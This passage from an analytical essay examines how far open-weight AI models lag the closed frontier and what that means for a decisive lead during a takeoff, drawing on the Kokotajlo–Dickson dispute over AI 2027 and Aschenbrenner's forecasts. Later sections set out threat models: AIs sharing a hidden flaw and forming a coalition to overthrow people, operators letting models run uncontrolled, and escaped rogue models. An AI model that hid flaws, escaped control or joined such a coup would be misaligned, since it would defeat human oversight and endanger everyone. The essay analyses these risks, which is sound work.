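The lag during a takeoff would therefore depend on where the new ideas came from. A company whose own AIs do its research, and which publishes nothing, advances on ideas its rivals don't have. Developers who publish their methods along with their weights give everyone new ideas, including the leader. Kokotajlo still thought that if one company did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, it would probably gain a decisive advantage.

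The lag would grow if the followers had too few chips to repeat the leader's work, and it would disappear if someone stole or leaked the leader's weights. If the leader ran into a technical limit, the others would have time to catch up. The 400-fold advantage therefore depends on progress becoming very fast, staying fast for at least four months and coming mainly from inside each project.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

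Kokotajlo and several colleagues described such a takeoff in their April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligent AI within about three years, ahead of a Chinese rival. The story has two endings, a "race" that may wipe out humanity and a "slowdown" in which people keep control.

Andrew Dickson objected on the forum LessWrong that the AI 2027 scenario left out open-weight models. In *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"...* (Dickson, 2025), he noted that the scenario uses the term "open source" only once, in an aside about activists. He didn't think open models had to be the main story. But because DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 were already public, he argued that a realistic scenario had to include either what people would do with those models' successors or why there wouldn't be any.

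Kokotajlo replied in the comments that a year, roughly the lag Dickson had assumed, was already a long time in AI. During an intelligence explosion, he wrote, it was so long that "it means irrelevance". If capability doubled every two weeks, a year would allow 26 doublings, putting the leader ahead by a factor of about 70 million. That figure isn't a realistic estimate, since some limit would surely intervene, but it shows why he gave the followers so little attention.

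Dickson asked for surveys or research to support the claim. Kokotajlo answered that it followed from the speed of the takeoff in *AI 2027*, and that he wouldn't trust a survey because hardly anyone had thought seriously about takeoff speeds. He gave no separate reason to ignore open models, so his answer depends on the takeoff being fast.

Dickson then applied a one-year lag to the scenario's dates. In February 2028, one of OpenBrain's models offers a plan for making and releasing mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Releasing them would probably destroy the biosphere. With the lag, almost anyone could have a model that offers such plans by February 2029. Dickson asked how a rogue AI of that level could be terrifying in 2028 and not worth mentioning a year later.

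Kokotajlo answered that the world would have changed by then. Superintelligent AIs would be working throughout the economy and the military, and would probably discover a terrorist group before it finished its weapon. If the group did release mirror life, the AIs would know how to stop it, or at least how to keep people safe. He thought that in the "race" ending the AIs would attack any rival that posed a real threat, though probably no rival would pose one. He stressed that he wasn't confident and encouraged Dickson to write a scenario of his own.

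The lag determines who would win a contest between the leader's AI and a downloaded one, but it doesn't make the downloaded one less dangerous to people. Instructions for a pathogen work just as well after a better AI exists, unless somebody uses that AI for defence. Kokotajlo's answer therefore requires the leader to keep control of its AI, deploy it almost everywhere and be allowed to police the rest of the world with it, all before the open-weight models arrive. If the lag were four months, as in 2026, instead of Dickson's year, the public would have the mirror-life model by June 2028.

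Dickson pointed out in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026) that the scenario never describes the surveillance this defence would need. He doubted that one country could impose it on all the others, even with the technical means, and he found few AI leaders willing to advocate it. He also worried about the period before superintelligence. He argued that by February 2026 leading models could already give some help with biological weapons, but there was no army of superintelligent defenders. A slower takeoff would make that period longer.

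This is a serious gap in Kokotajlo's position. A fast takeoff might produce the defenders in time, but anyone unsure of its speed has to plan for them to come late.

Kokotajlo had another reason for leaving out open models, which doesn't depend on superintelligence. He expected that until the end of 2027 they would be too weak to make a pandemic virus on their own, and he thought few groups wanted one. He said he would be a lot more concerned if somebody showed him, say, ten groups that would love to make such a virus and lacked only the expertise an AI could provide. Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million wants to cause destruction suggests many more candidates, but he was counting individuals, most of whom have no laboratory. Neither Kokotajlo nor Dickson counted such groups.

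### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that predicted AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. In one essay, *Lock Down the Labs* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), he forecast "far more divergence" between the closed frontier and open-source models, with a dramatic change in the next couple of years.

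He thought open models had done well because the leading laboratories used to publish their methods, which everyone could then use. The laboratories had since stopped publishing, just as they were about to need new methods. They were running out of internet text to train on, and he expected them to get past this "data wall" with techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, another essay in the series, he concluded that open source would have "a much harder time competing". He expected the new, unpublished methods to be worth more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times as large.

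Three months later, OpenAI introduced o1-preview, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, and kept the details of its method private. This was very close to what Aschenbrenner had in mind and should have suited his forecast best, but the forecast failed when DeepSeek released R1 only four months later. A commenter under Dickson's post recalled that everyone had copied reasoning within a few months, sometimes for less than $5,000.

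Later releases haven't fit the expectation of one leading project any better. On the index that yaroslavvb used, the gap between open and closed models peaked at almost ten months in December 2024, then narrowed to 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026. Epoch AI put it at four months in May 2026, and CAISI, using tougher tests, put it at eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even eight months is less than GPT-4's lead over Llama 3.1, which Meta released a month after Aschenbrenner's essays.

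SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* attributes the ups and downs to a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with an advance, and then the others work out what it did and close the gap. SemiAnalysis counts three such cycles, for early scaling, reasoning and agents. A forecast of divergence will look right for a while at the start of each one, so it is fairer to judge Aschenbrenner over the whole two years than at a single date.

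*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) also graded the forecast as wrong. It is a forum post, and its author disclosed that AI had probably written more than 30 per cent of it. The author promised to reopen the question if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. A commenter replied that the best models were still closed and that investors were clearly paying for that advantage. Both points are true, but Aschenbrenner predicted that the gap would grow, not just that it would exist.

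He expected American laboratories to pull far ahead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets", and he warned that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months if security didn't improve. A simpler explanation than leaks for the quick followers is that developers of open-weight models publish methods of their own and can learn from the outputs of models on sale. If a defender of the forecast counts every quick follower as evidence of a leak, nothing could have shown the forecast to be wrong.

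One fact in his favour is that a constant lag gives the leader a growing advantage when progress accelerates. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four, a four-month lag would mean a 2-fold advantage instead of a 1.5-fold one. But even a 2-fold advantage is far below the 10-fold to 100-fold advantage in computing that he expected the secrets to provide.

### What keeps the followers close

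Aschenbrenner's mistake shows that secrecy alone didn't hold the followers back, but they could still fall behind during a takeoff because they depend on several things that the leaders, or a handful of companies, could take away.

Seven companies account for most of the open-weight models close to the frontier, and any of them can stop publishing. Kokotajlo told Dickson that a release in 2028 was "not at all guaranteed", given the obvious risks. Meta has already stopped once. If the others also stopped, people could keep the models they had, but those models would fall another month behind the frontier every month.

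Chips would matter even if the releases continued. Once AIs do most AI research, a project's speed will depend partly on how many AIs it can run. Suppose the leader runs 100,000 copies of an AI researcher, and four months later a small company downloads an equally good one but can afford to run only 1,000 copies. The company will probably take longer than the leader did to reach the next stage, so its lag will grow, as will that of everyone else with less hardware.

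The commenter who wrote about copying reasoning saw a way around this. A fine-tune costing $4,500 had made DeepScaleR, a small open model that was very poor at almost everything else, competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics. If a similarly cheap technique could turn a medium-sized model into a weak general intelligence, one good research paper might be enough to spread the technique. This is possible, but skill at high-school mathematics is much narrower than general intelligence. Months later, the commenter wrote that they couldn't tell whether their prediction had been right, because companies didn't reveal enough about how they had improved their models.

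Followers also learn from the leaders' outputs. A commenter under *How did Leopold do?*, a 2026 evaluation of Aschenbrenner's predictions, claimed that Chinese laboratories only distil other models. This is too strong, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a technique that DeepSeek invented. The evaluation itself argues that if followers can cheaply distil the frontier, the leaders have no lasting advantage. That is right as long as the leaders sell access to their best models. A company that believed its AI was about to take off would have good reason to stop selling it and use it for research, and followers could then no longer train on its outputs just as the lag began to matter most.

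Leading developers already have models that nobody outside the company can use. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* describes future products still being tested and specialised models for AI research and development. Three months of internal use before release would turn a four-month lag into a seven-month one. If capability doubles every four months, that would increase the leader's advantage from 2 times to 3.4 times. If capability doubles every two weeks, the advantage would grow from about 400 times to about 38,000 times.

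Public comparisons leave out unreleased models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 had drawn attention by matching the agentic abilities of models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A month later, CAISI's tests put it six months behind overall, but they compared it only with models already on the market.

Theft would have the opposite effect. Aschenbrenner worried most that China would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. He thought China could then start its own explosion, even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish. If a company published such weights, every country with enough chips could start one.

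The second premise therefore describes the years from 2023 to 2026 well, but it is least reliable for the period the argument is about. A short lag has depended on leaders selling their best work and followers giving theirs away, and both have reasons to stop as AI becomes more powerful.

### Ahead of other AIs, or ahead of people

The first premise has a different problem. Any number of AIs could at the same time be far enough ahead of people to be dangerous, even if none were far enough ahead of the others to dominate them.

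The hope that many AIs would keep each other in check depends on the AIs being independent. Suppose each of ten AIs has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that will make it turn against people. If they were built separately and the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten have one is one in ten billion, but if they are copies of the same downloaded model, it could be as high as 10 per cent. Bostrom warned in 2016 that AIs built from one template might share a flaw, and open weights provide such a template.

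In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo said the most plausible disaster he could see had become something like "correlated automation failure", Christiano's term for many automated systems failing together. When a reader asked what he meant, he described powerful AI systems that decide the time has come, form a coalition and overthrow the human order, as in a coup. This scenario doesn't require any one system to be ahead of the rest.

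Real AIs fall between the two extremes in the example. Several companies train their own open-weight models, and users fine-tune them in different ways. But many users choose from the same few models, and distillation might pass a flaw from one company's model to another's. Having more models makes a shared failure less likely only if their developers made different mistakes.

A single person could also cause a loss of control by downloading a model, removing its restraints, giving it a dangerous goal and letting it run without supervision. Dickson expected more experiments like ChaosGPT, an AI agent whose operator instructed it to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing, but a more capable model might. If 10,000 people have a model and each has a one in a thousand chance of deliberately letting it run uncontrolled, at least one almost certainly will.

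Dickson concluded that a company such as Anthropic could solve the problem of controlling its own AIs and leave the general problem unsolved, because its methods would protect only the people who used them. This is a reason to doubt the idea that loss of control is mainly a problem for the leading laboratories. So far it is an argument about future models, since there is no substantial evidence that published weights have made loss of control more likely.

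The harm an escaped model could do also depends on the lag. If the leader's AI is under control and far more capable, it may be able to contain a rogue copy of last year's model. If open models are close behind, the defenders will be only slightly more capable than the rogue AI. The short lag therefore makes the leader less likely to dominate, but it also makes an escaped model harder to contain.

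Yudkowsky now worries less about who is in the lead. In 2022 he thought the first project mattered because only it might be able to stop the others. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods will kill everyone, because nobody knows how to give it goals that people would survive. On this view, it doesn't matter which country the builder is from, how careful it is, or whether it has close competitors.

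If they are right, the three-step argument fails at its first step, regardless of the evidence about open-weight models. That evidence can't support their conclusion either, because the conclusion depends on what superintelligent AI would want and be able to do, and the gap between GLM-5.3 and its closed competitors isn't evidence about that.

Open weights do affect their remedy, a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. The commenter who had written about cheap fine-tuning hoped the book would persuade people to support a "global halt with teeth", but compared the task to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Stopping that spread is feasible partly because enriched uranium is hard to make and the plants that make it are hard to hide. The largest training runs also need big buildings full of expensive chips, which governments could find and, if necessary, destroy. But a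 government has little chance of finding a researcher who spends a few thousand dollars improving a model that is already public. A halt could prevent the next large training run but couldn't recall the weights that companies had already posted, and a training technique discovered later might work on those too.
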